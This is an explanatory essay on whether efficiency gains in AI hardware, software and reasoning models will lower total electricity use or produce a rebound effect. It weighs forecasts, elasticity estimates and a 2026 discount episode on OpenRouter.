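People who expect efficiency to restrain demand point to earlier alarms about computing, including two cited by Oviedo and colleagues. According to a 1999 forecast, the internet could use half of America's electricity by 2010, but data centres peaked at around 2%. According to a 2015 projection, data centres would use 8,000 TWh a year by 2030, over a quarter of the world's electricity. More recent estimates for 2030 are 600 to 800 TWh, or about 2%.

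Koomey and Masanet write that data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, which led the industry to concentrate on efficiency. Use then grew more slowly until 2010, and grew little from 2010 to 2018. They see a similar start to the AI boom, when companies bought whatever hardware they could get and turned to efficiency only once shortages began to hold them back.

The computing that chips do per unit of energy doubled about every 1.6 years before 2000, but only every 2.6 years afterwards. The later rate is about 31% a year, far too slow to offset a tenfold rise in use within a few years. Most of any offset would have to come from better models, software and specialised chips. Koomey and Masanet think there is vast room for such improvements, because current technology is far from the physical limits of computing, but they say it is not yet clear how much of the growth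 in use these gains will offset.

### The case for a rebound

Greater efficiency can also increase use by lowering cost. This rebound effect can cancel part or all of the efficiency gain. If the extra use outweighs the gain, total consumption rises. This outcome is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

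Luccioni and colleagues argue that AI already shows this pattern. Nvidia shipped over a million more GPUs in 2024 than in 2023, although each generation of chips is more efficient. Data centres' PUE has fallen, yet their total energy use has risen. Luccioni and colleagues accept that past forecasts failed, partly because they overlooked efficiency gains, but say that AI will not necessarily follow the same course. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, goes further and calls the rebound effect one of the "most empirically supported mechanisms" behind those risks.

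*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that companies would put even a 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency and a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency into deeper reasoning and wider use rather than into saving energy. Reasoning makes this easy because a company can always let a model think for longer.

Hausfather makes a similar argument from history in The Climate Brink. He writes that AI chips do about 150 times as much arithmetic per joule as in 2016, and that gains this large would already have reduced AI's energy use if they were going to. Much of the 150-fold gain probably comes from newer chips using less precise numbers, since his other figure, a doubling every two years, gives only a 32-fold gain in a decade. He also calculates that his eight weeks of work with agents would have used 950 kWh on 2020 hardware instead of 170 kWh. That assumes he would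 have done the same work at more than five times the energy, but if there is a rebound effect, he would probably have done less.

Koomey and Masanet argue that demand is currently outpacing efficiency gains because a new technology is spreading quickly, not because the technology has become more efficient. Rising chip sales and electricity use fit both explanations.

### Telling a rebound from growth

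To measure a rebound, researchers need to know how much people would have used without the efficiency gain:

**rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving**

Suppose a company halves the energy per token and use then rises by 40%. Total energy falls from 1 to 0.7, a saving of 0.3 instead of the expected 0.5, so the rebound (the share of the expected saving lost to increased use) is 40%. But if use would have grown by 20% anyway, total energy without the improvement would have been 1.2. The expected saving is then 0.6 and the actual saving is 0.5, so the rebound is 17%. In this example, treating all growth as a response to efficiency more than doubles the estimated rebound.

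Economists often estimate this response from prices. Price elasticity is the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. If prices fall in line with energy per token, an efficiency gain of g multiplies total energy by

**g^(elasticity − 1)**

With an elasticity below 1, total energy falls. With an elasticity above 1, it rises.

Published estimates lie on both sides of this threshold. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. At that rate, a tenfold efficiency gain would cut total energy use by nearly 90%. But they compared different models rather than following price changes over time. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides some of the effect of price. They also mention some evidence of a Jevons paradox among very cheap models, but they didn't formally test for it.

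Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, report preliminary short-run elasticities just above 1 and conclude that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox. With an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold efficiency gain would raise total energy use by only 26%, but it would still save no energy.

Both calculations assume that prices follow energy use, but electricity accounts for only a small percentage of most prices. A technique that saved power without producing more tokens would hardly change the price, so it should cause little rebound. Faster software and chips would lower prices more, because they also spread the much larger cost of hardware over more tokens.

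OpenAI ran something closer to an experiment from 27 July to 14 August 2026, when it offered large discounts on two of its smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose 1.1-fold. Most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other companies' models, so much of the increase was customers switching, which could save energy if they had been using larger models.

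Use of the two models was higher after the discounts ended than during them, which OpenRouter attributes mostly to a few very heavy users. Some customers may have built products on the discounted models and kept using those models at full price. A short-run elasticity would not capture lasting effects like this. But the discounts did not change the energy used per token, and one platform's records cannot show what happened to total electricity use.

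In a convincing test, randomly chosen customers would get an efficiency gain and the lower price or higher usage limit that goes with it. Researchers would then compare their total use of all companies' models with other customers' use, and measure the electricity. No published study has done this. a16z's *Jevons or Bust* found that token prices fell while paid use rose, but it concludes only that lower prices seem to drive demand and that "it's a little hard to tell".

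Price data would also miss part of any rebound in reasoning, because subscribers pay a flat fee and companies decide how long a model reasons by default. If a company makes each token cheaper and then sets its model to think for longer, energy use can rise even though customers ask the same number of questions. Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern, with lower token prices and a higher cost per task at max effort, but Anthropic may have wanted a stronger model.

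When chips are scarce and every available one is busy, electricity use depends mainly on how many chips companies have installed. More efficient software then lets companies generate more tokens but doesn't lower their electricity bills. It could still reduce the number of chips they buy later.

### What reasoning replaces

Reasoning can replace a larger model, several failed attempts or time a person would have spent working, so its energy use does not always come on top of other energy use.

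The evidence for efficiency gains is strongest where small models replace larger ones. Oviedo and colleagues cite reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that performed about as well as models three to five times their size. They also report that, for mathematics, programming and some agent tasks, small models can use a tenth to a hundredth of the energy of models with more than 100 billion parameters. Switching to a small model saves energy only if people stop using the larger one. On OpenRouter, small open models lost share during 2025 as developers moved to medium and large ones. However, Aubakirova and colleagues note that many people run small models on their own machines, where the platform cannot count them.

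In ordinary chat, reasoning rarely saves energy by avoiding repeated attempts. By Oviedo and colleagues' medians, one long answer uses as much energy as about 13 short ones, and few people ask the same question 13 times. Savings are more likely with agents because their failed attempts use much more energy. At 150 Wh per prompt, an extra 4 Wh of reasoning per prompt would be offset if it prevented one wasted prompt in about 38.

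Savings from replacing human work are harder to establish. A long answer uses as much electricity as a 50-watt laptop in just under five minutes, so it saves energy if it lets someone switch the laptop off five minutes sooner. But most people would probably go on to another task. Luccioni and colleagues call this a time rebound effect, and its size depends on what people do with the time they save. An hour of reading, for example, uses far less energy than an hour of driving.
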